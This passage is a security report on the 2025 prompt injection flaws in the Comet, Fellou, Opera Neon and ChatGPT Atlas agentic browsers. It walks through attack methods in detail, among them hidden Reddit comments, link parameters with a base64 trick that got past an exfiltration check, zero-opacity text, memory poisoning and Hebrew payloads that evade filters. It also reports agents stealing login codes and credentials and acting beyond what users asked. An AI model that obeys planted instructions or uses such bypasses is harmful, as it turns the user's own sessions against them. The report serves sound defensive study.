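# Shared causes of the 2025 prompt injection flaws in AI browsers: Comet, Fellou, Opera Neon and ChatGPT Atlas

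## What is an agentic browser, and how can a web page give it orders?

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI model that can open pages, click, type and submit forms for the user. The user makes a request in plain language, such as "book me a flight to London next Friday", and the browser works through the pages needed to complete it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout as a normal browser window with a side-panel assistant that can answer questions about the page or operate it. Researchers had already built such agents, but in 2025 several companies released them as complete browsers.

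Within months, security researchers showed that text on a web page, in an image or in a link could take over such an agent and make it act against its user. The researchers built these attacks as proofs of concept, to show that they worked, and did not aim them at real victims. Much of the research concerned four products.

Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, then made it free to everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*. Fellou, from a Silicon Valley company of the same name, launched in April 2025 and released a "Concept Edition" worldwide, with a free tier, on 2 September, according to the company's press release *World's First Spatial Agentic Browser That Works While You Rest*. The Norwegian browser company Opera released Opera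 Neon to a first group of users on 30 September, then ended the waiting list on 11 December and opened Neon to anyone who would pay $19.90 a month (Opera, 2025). OpenAI announced Atlas for macOS only on 21 October in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), with "agent mode", which clicks and types, as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users.

### One cycle of the agent

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) defines a browser agent as a loop. Suppose a user opens a long forum thread about a laptop and asks the assistant to list the main complaints.

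The browser first collects content from the page. Depending on the product, this may be all or part of the text, a screenshot, or the labels that identify elements such as buttons and menus for screen readers. Atlas relies on these labels, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on the day it launched. The browser then combines the page content with the user's request, and usually with the vendor's standing instructions and a record of earlier steps. Together these form the prompt, which is all the text and images the model receives at one step.

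The model responds to the prompt with an action in a form the browser can execute, such as opening an address, clicking a button, typing some words, or finishing with an answer. Ordinary program code, not the model, carries out the action. If the action was a click on "next page", page two of the thread loads, its content goes into a new prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The user's request enters this loop once, at the start, but page content enters at every step, so on a long task most of the prompt may be text that strangers wrote. The prompt also includes a record of earlier steps, which Wang and colleagues call the interaction history. They point out that data from one page can remain available to the agent after it has moved to another. For example, a bank balance read three steps ago may still be in the prompt when the agent opens a forum.

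### Cookies, sessions and the wall between sites

A web server cannot link one request to a visitor's earlier requests unless something in the request identifies the visitor. After a user logs in with a password, the site therefore sends the browser a small piece of data, called a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests to that site. As long as the site accepts the cookie as proof that requests come from the user, the browser has a logged-in session, and the user can, for example, open their mail without typing the password again.

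An agent that works in the user's browser sends the user's cookies with its requests, so websites treat them as coming from the logged-in user. Opera advertised this as a convenience, because Neon's agent works inside the browser session "where you're already logged in" and users don't have to give their passwords to a cloud service. OpenAI barred agent mode in Atlas from reading saved passwords. That limit is sensible but narrower than it sounds, because an agent with a valid session cookie doesn't need the password. OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent does not use existing cookies.

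A browser may be logged in to a user's bank, mailbox and employer at the same time, while also holding whatever page the user opened last. The same-origin policy keeps these apart by stopping code from one site from reading content from another. Suppose a user has a shop open in one tab and a bank in the next. Without the policy, a script on the shop's page could request the bank's page and read the balance. With the policy, the browser compares the two pages' origins and blocks the read.

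Wang and colleagues write the origin of a page *w* as a triple, o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w)), where the scheme is http or https, the host is the site's name and the port is a number that identifies the service on the site's server. A script may read data only if its own page and the data's page agree in all three, so the http and https versions of one page count as different origins.

This makes the policy a hard boundary, meaning one that ordinary program code enforces whatever the model decides. But it restricts only scripts. A person can still read a balance in one tab and type it into another, and the browser should not prevent that. An agent reads and types much as a person does, so it can read the bank's page in one cycle and fill in a box on the shop's page in the next without any script reaching across origins. Artem Chaikin and Shivan Sahib, of the browser company Brave,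 disclosed a flaw of this kind in Comet in August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, they called the traditional protections "effectively useless" once an assistant follows a page's instructions. That is fair for what the agent reads and writes, though the policy still stops scripts. Wang and colleagues later measured such transfers between origins in the agentic browsers they tested, including some that involved no attacker.

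### Direct and indirect prompt injection

So far, the agent has used its broad access for the person who asked. The trouble begins when some of the page content is phrased as an instruction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to a mistake by developers. They combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. The model has no such boundary. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

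In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, as when someone tells a customer-service chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker does not need access to the system, only a place to write that the agent may later read. Indirect injection is the more serious threat for browsers because the victim is the user, who may have asked only for a summary, while someone who injects instructions into their own browser mostly puts their own accounts at risk.

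People use the term "prompt injection" differently. Willison, who coined it, would call many of the direct attacks "jailbreaking" and treat them as a separate problem. He thinks the distinction matters because developers who confuse the two conclude that the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor, and ignore the risk to their own users.

The payload is the text or image that carries the attacker's instructions, and the entry channel is how it reaches the model. In the 2025 findings, the entry channels were comments, screenshots, links and the address bar. A payload can be invisible to the user, such as white text on a white background, but it doesn't have to be. Hossen's payload was a two-sentence note that looked like an ordinary office reminder and did not tell the agent to disregard its task.

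Vendors have acknowledged this risk. OpenAI's launch announcement for Atlas warned that instructions hidden in a web page or an email could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user has logged in. A day later Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Anthropic used similar language about a newer browser agent, writing in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* that its safeguards "meaningfully reduce the risk but can't eliminate it".

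### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the underlying pattern, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

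The compiler had permission to access that file, though the user did not, and it used that permission on the user's behalf with no way to tell whose authority it was exercising. A program that holds legitimate authority and can be tricked into using it for someone else is called a confused deputy.

Hossen applies the idea to browser agents. The logged-in session supplies the authority, the page supplies the target (which link to open, which button to press), and nothing checks that the two belong together. In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct until its developers added the licence. Similarly, if an assistant can only summarise web pages, a planted instruction might spoil its summary. If the same assistant also has the user's sessions and browser controls, the instruction can reach the user's mail.

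David C points out a limit to this parallel. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy by making it state which authority it is using for each request. He argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot remove the confusion. Whether this rules out agentic browsers altogether or only some designs depends on how much the code around the model can restrain what it does.

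### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, before Comet's release, Willison (2025) described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* the three things an AI agent must have for an attacker to use it to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to a place the attacker can read. Security people call that last step exfiltration.

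Willison was writing about agents in general, and warned in particular against combining tools from different suppliers. A browser agent comes with its tools already connected. A user might ask it to find an order number in their email and fill in a shop's returns form. The mailbox is private data. It is also untrusted content, since anyone can send the user an email, and so is the shop's page if customers can post reviews on it. Submitting the form is external communication. Opening a page can also send data out, because the browser sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain private data. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way out, and every browser makes web requests.

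The user in this example was not careless, and nobody misconfigured anything. The browser may have these capabilities even when the task doesn't require them. Chaikin and Sahib asked why a browser should be able to open an email account and read from every logged-in site when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion.

Willison's trifecta describes a browser agent as people ordinarily use it, but an agent in logged-out mode loses most of its access to private data. The trifecta concerns theft, and an agent can also do harm without sending out any secret, by buying something or changing a setting. In Hossen's tests, an agent approved a third party's request for access to the user's account. An attacker needs only a planted instruction and a live session to cause this kind of harm.

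### Four proposed causes

The attacks reported in 2025 targeted different browsers and entered through different channels. Still, Chaikin and Sahib's report on Comet contains signs of four weaknesses that all the browsers might share. Each is a hypothesis that the evidence could contradict.

1. Page content and the user's request went into one prompt, and the model could not reliably tell them apart. If this is right, successful attacks should involve attacker-written text that the model took for the user's wishes, whatever the entry channel.
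2. The agent acted with the user's logged-in access. If this is right, the same payload should achieve far less in a browser with no sessions to exploit.
3. Data had open routes out of the browser. If this is right, closing those routes should defeat theft even when the model obeys the payload, though it would not prevent an unwanted purchase.
4. Vendors' patches blocked one attack at a time. This cannot explain why the first attack on a product worked, only why later ones did. The sign to look for is a variant that succeeds after a fix, and Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet remained open to the kind of attack they had described after it appeared to be patched.

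## What did researchers find in Comet, Fellou, Opera Neon and Atlas?

Most of the 2025 findings came from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Brave, which published attacks on Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon, makes a competing browser and was building an agent for its assistant, Leo. Chaikin and Sahib found the first Comet flaw while comparing existing products with the agent they planned for Leo. LayerX, which attacked Comet and Atlas, sells browser security, and NeuralTrust, which attacked Atlas, sells security products for AI agents. The vendors of the attacked browsers, by contrast, had an interest in low severity ratings, which protect a new product.

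This does not make any demonstration false, but it is a reason to distinguish what researchers made a browser do from what they warned it might do, and to put more trust in results confirmed by someone with no stake in them or with a stake in denying them.

### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

Chaikin and Sahib reported their first attack on Comet to Perplexity on 25 July 2025 and published it on 20 August. The entry channel was a comment on Reddit. They put the payload behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. An attacker using this channel needs a Reddit account but no website. The user opened the thread, clicked Comet's button for summarising the page, and did nothing more. The agent then took these steps:

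1. It opened the user's account page on Perplexity's site and read the email address there.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page under a slightly altered address, with an extra dot after ".ai", and asked to log in with that email address. Perplexity sent a one-time password to the user's mailbox.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

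The extra dot let the agent start a new login even though the user was already logged in to Perplexity. Browsers treat the address with the dot as a different host, so the existing session did not apply. Without a new login, the site would have had no reason to send a login code.

The attack used the user's sessions at Perplexity and Gmail. It must have used one at Reddit too, since only account holders can comment there. It posted the data as a public comment, which the attacker could then read.

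Chaikin and Sahib wrote that an attacker who has the victim's email address and login code can take over their Perplexity account. Their steps end with the reply, so they demonstrated the theft of a working code but only described the takeover. The takeover would take little more, because the login page requires that code. Attacks on the other targets they mentioned, such as banks and saved passwords, are further from what they demonstrated. An agent that can open a mailbox and read a message can probably open a bank's page and read a balance, but a bank may close idle sessions within minutes or require a second confirmation before a payment.

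Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability within two days. Chaikin and Sahib don't mention a severity rating from the company, but the acknowledgement is useful evidence that the flaw was real, since Perplexity had nothing to gain from confirming a competitor's finding.

### CometJacking: a link that carried the request

On 27 August, a week after Brave's publication, LayerX told Perplexity about another attack on Comet, which became known as CometJacking. The attack came through a link and needed no malicious text on any page.

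Perplexity lets a link start a conversation with its assistant. The question is in the link's query string, the part of a web address that passes values to a site, and Comet gives it to the assistant when the link opens. This is useful for sharing a question, but it also lets whoever writes the link choose what the assistant is asked. An attack required only that the user click the link or visit a page that silently redirected the browser to it.

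The query string could also include a setting called "collection". LayerX found that any unrecognised value made the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web. That memory can hold an email the user asked Comet to rewrite, or the details of a meeting it arranged. The request could also reach the user's connectors, which link the assistant to outside services the user has authorised, such as Gmail and Google Calendar.

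In one of LayerX's two main demonstrations, clicking the link made the assistant copy all the messages in the connected email account and send them to LayerX's server. In the other, the assistant did the same with the user's calendar invitations. The assistant got this data through its memory and connectors, rather than by opening Gmail in a tab with the user's cookie. This slightly widens the second proposed cause, because an attacker can exploit any authority the user has given the agent, of which a logged-in session is only the most common kind.

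The assistant sent the data to LayerX's server in a web request. Perplexity had a safeguard against sending sensitive data out directly, but LayerX got past it by having the assistant first encode the data in base64, which rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Perplexity's check didn't recognize the encoded text as mail, but anyone who received the string could decode it because base64 uses no secret key.

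LayerX called the flaw a "critical vulnerability", but Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". If the email demonstration worked as LayerX described, Perplexity was wrong, because copying a mailbox to a stranger's server is a security impact. But the evidence that it worked is LayerX's own account, which Perplexity did not confirm.

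LayerX also gave inconsistent accounts of how much an attacker could take. Its summary refers to data the user has already exposed to the assistant, such as an email the assistant helped write, but its demonstration covered every message in the account. Even in the narrower case, an attacker would get private correspondence. LayerX said a compromised agent could also send emails as the user or search company drives, but did not demonstrate either.

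### Faint text in a screenshot

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave published two more attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* on 21 October, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. One was on Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. An attacker could write instructions on the page in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. When a user took a screenshot that included the text and asked a question, Comet extracted the words from the image and passed them to the model along with the question.

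Chaikin and Kaul Sahib suspected that Comet used optical character recognition, which extracts text from images, but they couldn't be sure because Comet's code is not public. Whatever the method, the payload entered as an image, so a filter on the page's text would not have caught it.

Brave's researchers gave much less detail about what happened after the injection. They wrote that the injected commands tell the AI to use its browser tools maliciously, but named no account that the agent opened and no destination for any data. Quartz reported that a user asked Comet to summarize a page containing an image, and that Comet then went to the user's Perplexity account, extracted the email address and sent it to an external server. But Brave's attack began with a screenshot, and the theft of a Perplexity email address was part of its August demonstration, so Quartz may have merged the two. The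 safer reading is that Brave demonstrated the injection through a screenshot and described the harm that could follow.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and told the company the next day that it planned to publish. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib do not list a reply from Perplexity or give a severity rating.

### Visible text in Fellou

In October, the researchers also found that Fellou showed "some resistance" to hidden instructions but still passed visible page text to its model as trusted input. An attacker could therefore put malicious instructions in the page's visible text.

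The attack on Fellou required less from the user than the other page-based attacks. The user only had to ask the assistant to go to a website. The browser then sent the site's content to the model, even if the user hadn't asked for a summary or analysis, which Chaikin and Kaul Sahib called surprising. The page's text could then override or change the user's request. Nolan (2025) summarized this in Fortune as a claim that simply navigating to a malicious page could trigger the attack. Brave's claim was slightly narrower, since the user had to ask the assistant to go there.

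The payload was visible, so a watchful user could have spotted it, but this is weak protection because people usually stop reading the pages an agent visits once they hand it a task.

Like the screenshots, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's written account ends with the agent misusing its tools. They don't say which session the agent used or whether any data left the browser, though they warn about logged-in accounts in general, including those with banks, employers and email providers. Fellou received the report on 20 August, two months before publication, which was the longest notice any vendor in that post had. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib record no response from the company, so its view of the severity is unknown.

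### Opera Neon and the ten per cent dispute

In October, Brave withheld the details of one more attack at the vendor's request. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib published them about a week later in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*. The payload was text in an HTML element with its opacity set to zero, which made it invisible on the page. When the user visited the page and asked Neon's assistant to summarise or analyse it, Neon processed the whole HTML structure, including the invisible element.

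The agent then used the user's logged-in session to open their Opera account page, read the email address and send it to the attacker's server. This let one site steal data from another, which the same-origin policy prevents when a script attempts it, though the only data taken was an email address. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib said the same method could extract credit card details from a user logged in to a bank, but they did not demonstrate this.

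Brave and Opera gave different accounts of how Opera handled the report. According to Brave's timeline, Brave submitted it on 14 October through Bugcrowd, a service companies use to receive vulnerability reports. Opera closed it as "Not Applicable" on 17 October. On 20 October, Opera wrote that it had dismissed the report by accident, and asked Brave to delay publication.

Opera wrote that the system had rejected the submission as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, and that its team didn't notice the report until a routine manual check on 20 October, the day before Brave's announced publication date. The two accounts can both be true, since "Not Applicable" may be the label that the system attached to a rejected placeholder. Opera also wrote that the report included a detailed proof of concept, which seems slightly at odds with its explanation,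 but a video with few written instructions would fit both statements.

Opera concluded that the risk from the attack was low. It reproduced the attack in only 10% of its tries, which it attributed to the unpredictability of AI models. It also rated the attack's complexity as high, because the attacker had to lure a user to a particular page and the user then had to give the right command. Opera added that Neon had built-in protections that could contain such attacks.

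A 10% success rate is low for an attack on one chosen person, but it is more worrying on a page that many people visit. If the attack succeeds on each summary request with probability *p* = 0.1, independently of the others, the attacker can expect *np* thefts from *n* requests, or 100 from 1,000. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. A user who makes *k* such requests loses the data at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*, which passes one half at the seventh request.

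The 10% is also hard to interpret because Opera did not say how many attempts it made. If it made ten attempts and one succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. Brave did not publish a success rate.

Opera's point about luring the victim is fair. The Neon demonstration needed people to visit the attacker's page, whereas Brave's Reddit attack could catch them on a site they already used. Neon was also in Early Access, so few people could have fallen victim. But the "right command" was a request for a summary, which is one of the most ordinary things to ask of such a browser. "Low risk" was a reasonable description of the immediate danger to Neon's users in October 2025, but not of the danger the flaw would pose in a widely used product. Opera confirmed that the attack worked, even though it had every reason to find otherwise.

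### Atlas in its first week

People began posting attacks on Atlas the day it launched. In *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Tangermann reported one by an AI security researcher who uses the name P1njc70r. The researcher wrote an instruction in barely legible grey text in a Google Doc. When the user asked for a summary of the document, Atlas replied "Trust No AI" instead.

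The technology news site The Register repeated the attack and got the same result, according to Tangermann. The Register has no browser or security product to promote, so its test gives the finding independent support. The finding is modest, because the agent gave a wrong answer but used no account beyond the open document and sent no data anywhere.

Quartz reported a more serious result from a test in which instructions hidden in ordinary online documents made Atlas change settings without the user's consent. The payload led to an action as well as a false answer, though the action affected the browser and not one of the user's accounts. Tangermann also quoted Johann Rehberger, another AI security researcher, who offered an expert assessment rather than a further demonstration. He said that OpenAI's controls made attacks harder but that crafted web content could still make Atlas use its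 tools.

OpenAI did not rate these findings individually. When Nolan (2025) asked for comment for *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, the company referred her to the statement by its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who had called the general problem of prompt injection unsolved. Stuckey also listed what OpenAI had done before launch, including extensive red-teaming and training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions. According to OpenAI's help page, as Tangermann quoted it, the agent also could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and would not be logged in to the user's accounts without specific approval.

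Those limits may be one reason the early Atlas demonstrations did so little damage. Another may be that the testers were in a hurry, since a harmless phrase on the screen is quick to produce and easy to share on launch day.

#### The clipboard

Nolan also described an attack by an unnamed social media user. A button on a web page had a hidden action that copied a malicious link to the clipboard. When the agent pressed the button while working through the site for its user, the link replaced whatever that person had last copied. If they later pasted without looking, the browser could open a phishing site, which imitates a real one to collect login details, including the one-time codes that protect an account when someone has stolen the password.

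The demonstration showed the clipboard being overwritten, while the theft of login details was only described as a consequence. The attack did not use the user's sessions or send private data out of the browser. In the scenario, the user would type their login details into the fake site themselves.

This attack fits the label of prompt injection badly, though Nolan counted it among the prompt injection attacks on Atlas. The page's own code does the copying once the model clicks an ordinary-looking button, as a person might. The model doesn't have to read a planted instruction or mistake it for the user's wish, so keeping page text out of the prompt's instructions would not prevent the attack.

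#### The omnibox

Three days after Atlas launched, NeuralTrust published *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025), which describes an attack through the browser's omnibox. The omnibox accepts both web addresses and requests to the AI, so Atlas has to decide which it has received. Jordà wrote a string that looked like a web address but was invalid, and included instructions to the agent in it. When the string failed the test for an address, Atlas treated all of it as a request from the user.

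The user had to paste the string into the omnibox, or click it so that it landed there. In the demonstration, the agent then opened NeuralTrust's website without using an account or sending out any data. Users expect a website to open after they paste a link, so the visible effect was close to nothing. The result still matters because the text ended up in the omnibox. Jordà argued that Atlas may apply fewer checks to a request there than to text on a page, because the request appears to come directly from the user.

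Jordà presented two more harmful uses under the heading "Real-world abuse examples", which makes them sound more established than they are. In one, a "Copy link" button gives the user the string, and the agent opens a copy of Google's login page. In the other, the string contains an instruction to go to Google Drive and delete the user's Excel files. Jordà wrote that the agent "may" delete the files using the user's session, but reported no test in which it did. Without a demonstration, it is unclear whether OpenAI's rule about specific approval for logged-in accounts would have stopped the agent, or whether the user might have already approved access for another task.

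NeuralTrust found, confirmed and published the flaw all on 24 October, and its timeline includes no earlier report to OpenAI. According to Futurism, OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment, so there is no account from OpenAI of the flaw's severity to compare with NeuralTrust's.

#### Tainted memories

LayerX published an attack on ChatGPT's memory, the feature that stores details about a user and uses them in later conversations. LayerX presented it as the first vulnerability in Atlas, although it affected ChatGPT users in any browser.

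The attack relied on cross-site request forgery, a much older technique in which a page on one site makes the visitor's browser send a request, along with the visitor's cookie, to another site where the visitor is logged in. The same-origin policy does not prevent this by itself, because it mainly stops the first site from reading the reply, and the attacker only needs the request to arrive.

In LayerX's attack, the user clicked a link to a malicious page while logged in to ChatGPT. The page forged a request that wrote hidden instructions into the user's ChatGPT memory. The instructions had no visible effect until the user next asked ChatGPT for something. In the demonstration, the user asked for a program, and ChatGPT added a line that fetched code from an outside server. A user who ran the program would also run the attacker's code. ChatGPT included a warning, but LayerX described it as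 an easily missed side note.

OpenAI said on its help page that agent mode could not read or write ChatGPT memories. That limit would not have stopped the forged request, which came from the malicious page, not the agent.

LayerX demonstrated the altered program. It withheld the technical details, which protects users but leaves outsiders with little to check. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), LayerX also said that in its tests, ordinary requests made after the memory had been tainted "could trigger" data exfiltration, but it published no example of private data leaving an account. It said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI.

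LayerX gave two reasons why Atlas users were in greater danger than other ChatGPT users. Atlas users are logged in to ChatGPT by default, which matters for a forged request, and Atlas blocked very few malicious pages. Of 103 real attacks that LayerX tried, Atlas let through 97 (94.2%), while Chrome let through 53% and Edge 47%. In an earlier run of the test, Comet let through 93%.

LayerX concluded from these figures that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing. Atlas let through about 78% more attacks than Chrome and about twice as many as Edge, so the 90% is a relative figure, roughly midway between the two. The gap is large, but it concerns the ordinary filtering of bad websites, which Atlas could improve without changing its agent.

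#### A false sidebar

Researchers at SquareX showed that a malicious browser extension could display a fake AI sidebar in both Comet and Atlas and trick users into visiting harmful sites, as DIGIT reported. They claimed that the fake sidebar could also lead users to run commands that steal data or give an attacker lasting access to the machine. The attack requires the victim to install the extension first, and it deceives the user rather than the model.

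### Did anyone steal logged-in data from Atlas?

None of these demonstrations took private data from a user's logged-in account through Atlas. In late December, Fortune (2025) described the outside tests as showing that a few hidden words could manipulate the agent's behaviour. A less publicised test from 2025 may have gone further. OpenAI also attacked Atlas internally, and explained in December that its automated attacker had access to the agent's private reasoning, an advantage no outsider had.

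Clearer evidence came in 2026, when *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a LayerX attack on six agents, including Atlas and Comet. A malicious page set the agent a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, to make it treat the situation as a game in which the usual rules did not apply. The page then sent the agent to the victim's work repository on GitHub, a site where developers store code. All six agents copied login credentials from the repository and sent them to the attacker. LayerX had put a harmless text file there for the test, but the agents reached it through a logged-in account, and none flagged the theft.

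The vendors again disagreed about how serious the finding was. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, that Perplexity closed the report without acting, and that Fellou did not respond.

Researchers at the security company Zenity reported attacks on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026, about three months after its launch, and presented them in August. Antipov (2026), in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, described how the researchers placed a link to a fake newsletter page in a comment on X. The page contained hidden instructions in Hebrew, chosen to get past safety filters built for English. When a user asked Atlas only to sign up for the newsletter, it also followed the hidden instructions and sent the same message to all the user's WhatsApp contacts.

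On Amazon, Atlas added a new delivery address and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI had protected the checkout separately, so the agent could not complete the purchase directly. Zenity's instructions then had the agent ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus accepted the request as if it came from the customer. These actions did not steal data, but they used logged-in access, which the 2025 tests of Atlas had not done.

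According to Antipov, Zenity's Michael Bargury said that Atlas had the most safeguards of the AI browsers his company tested, and that products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were more vulnerable. So the mild results of 2025 may partly reflect Atlas's better protection, but they don't show that it was sufficient. OpenAI changed Atlas between October 2025 and the 2026 tests, so those tests can't prove that the earlier version would have leaked a user's data. They do make it unlikely that immunity explains the lack of a publicly known theft in Atlas's first ten weeks.

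### The findings against the first three causes

In the table, "demonstrated" means someone reported making the browser do it in a test. "Described" means the finder, or journalists covering the finding, said it could happen, and "not shown" means neither. The columns match the first three proposed causes: mixed instructions, the user's access and open routes out.

Only three findings demonstrate the whole chain, two in Comet and one in Opera Neon. Perplexity acknowledged the Reddit attack but rejected the CometJacking report, and Opera reproduced the attack on Neon. The evidence that all four browsers shared the first weakness is much stronger than the evidence that they shared the other two, because the 2025 findings on Fellou and Atlas mostly show only that the model obeyed, not what happened afterwards. The clipboard and false sidebar attacks are evidence against the claim that confused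 instructions caused every flaw.

The second column needs qualifying for the tainted memory attack, which depended on the user's ChatGPT session but used it through a forged request from a web page rather than through the agent.

| Finding in 2025 | Attacker's text taken for the user's wishes | Agent acted with the user's access | Private data left the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment (Brave) | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
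| Comet, link parameters (LayerX) | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, through memory and connectors | Demonstrated |
| Comet, screenshot (Brave) | Demonstrated | Described | Described |
| Fellou, visible page text (Brave) | Demonstrated | Described | Described |
| Opera Neon, zero-opacity text (Brave) | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Atlas, Google Docs text (P1njc70r) | Demonstrated | Not shown | Not shown |
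| Atlas, clipboard (unnamed user) | Not shown | Not shown | Described, through phishing |
| Atlas, omnibox string (NeuralTrust) | Demonstrated | Described | Described, through phishing |
| Atlas, tainted memories (LayerX) | Demonstrated | Not shown | Described |
| Comet and Atlas, false sidebar (SquareX) | Not shown | Not shown | Described |

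## Why did page text count as a user's instruction?

### One sequence, several authors

This table shows a simplified prompt for the earlier forum example, in which the user asked for the main complaints about a laptop. Descriptions replace the real role markers.

| Order | Text in the prompt | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You help people use the web. | Vendor |
| 2 | (marker that opens the user's turn) | Vendor's code |
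| 3 | List the main complaints about this laptop. | User |
| 4 | (marker that opens outside content) | Vendor's code |
| 5 | The fan is loud and the hinge is loose. | Forum member |
| 6 | Mention the battery first. | Another forum member |

The model receives only the middle column, as one run of tokens. Line 6 might be one member's advice to another who is about to write to the manufacturer, or an attempt to steer the assistant's summary. The wording fits both readings, and the sentence has the same grammatical form as the user's request in line 3.

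If the tokens are x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. Nothing in this expression records who wrote a token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the individual tokens don't carry that information either. A conventional model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embedding wherever the token occurs. The word "battery" therefore enters the model in the same form whether the user or a stranger wrote it. The model has to infer from the surrounding tokens whether to carry out a sentence or just read it, which it learns to do in training.

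Developers decide where the page goes in the prompt and what surrounds it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examines these choices in Browser Use, an open-source agent. The agent's base prompt had no warning about planted instructions and no markers to set page content apart. The page's HTML came at the end of the prompt. Language models tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a prompt, so this placement favored the attacker's text.

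Comet is harder to inspect. Its code is closed, and according to Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, the model runs and plans on Perplexity's servers. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that Comet fed part of a page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions, but they inferred this from behaviour they observed from outside. Comet might have labelled the text as page content, and the model might have followed instructions in it anyway. Outside tests can't easily distinguish the two cases, and the difference matters because a missing label is simple to add.

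### How much a label can do

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes a typical labelling defence. It puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only the bracketed instruction. Each time the agent reads something, the defence adds a reminder and labels the outside content with a phrase such as "untrusted data". These additions are also text in the same prompt, and they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

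David C cites Microsoft research that found marking data sections makes injection harder, and adds that even XML tags, which are plain-text labels at the start and end of a passage, can help. But an attacker can also type brackets and tags, and can follow a fake closing tag with text that looks like a new request.

Model developers have a stronger kind of label, the role markers in lines 2 and 4 of the table, which are special tokens that the provider's code inserts. Developers train models to treat text after the user's marker as commands and text after the outside-content marker as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models track these markers internally. They put passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role markers in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's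 internal activity. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

When the researchers placed user-style text from real conversations inside the marker for outside content, the probes still gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's, depending on the model. The probability for outside content never exceeded 20%. Style affected the result more than the marker did, even though the researchers had trained the probes using only markers.

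To find out whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page. They kept the malicious command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the probes scored the command as least like a user's, and in 70% in the group where they scored it as most like a user's. The researchers probed four open-weight models, not the ones in the four browsers, so these percentages don't apply to Comet or Atlas. The explanation probably does, because those products also rely on language models that read instructions and data in one sequence.

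A model can also treat text as an instruction because of where it appears in the prompt. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. The model scored perfectly on one test, but its success rate fell below 50% when they inserted a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. The right text had come nearest the start of the prompt during training, so the model had learned to give authority to whatever appeared there. Adding training examples with the extra sentences reduced the problem, but the researchers expected the model to learn other shortcuts.

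### The comparison with SQL injection

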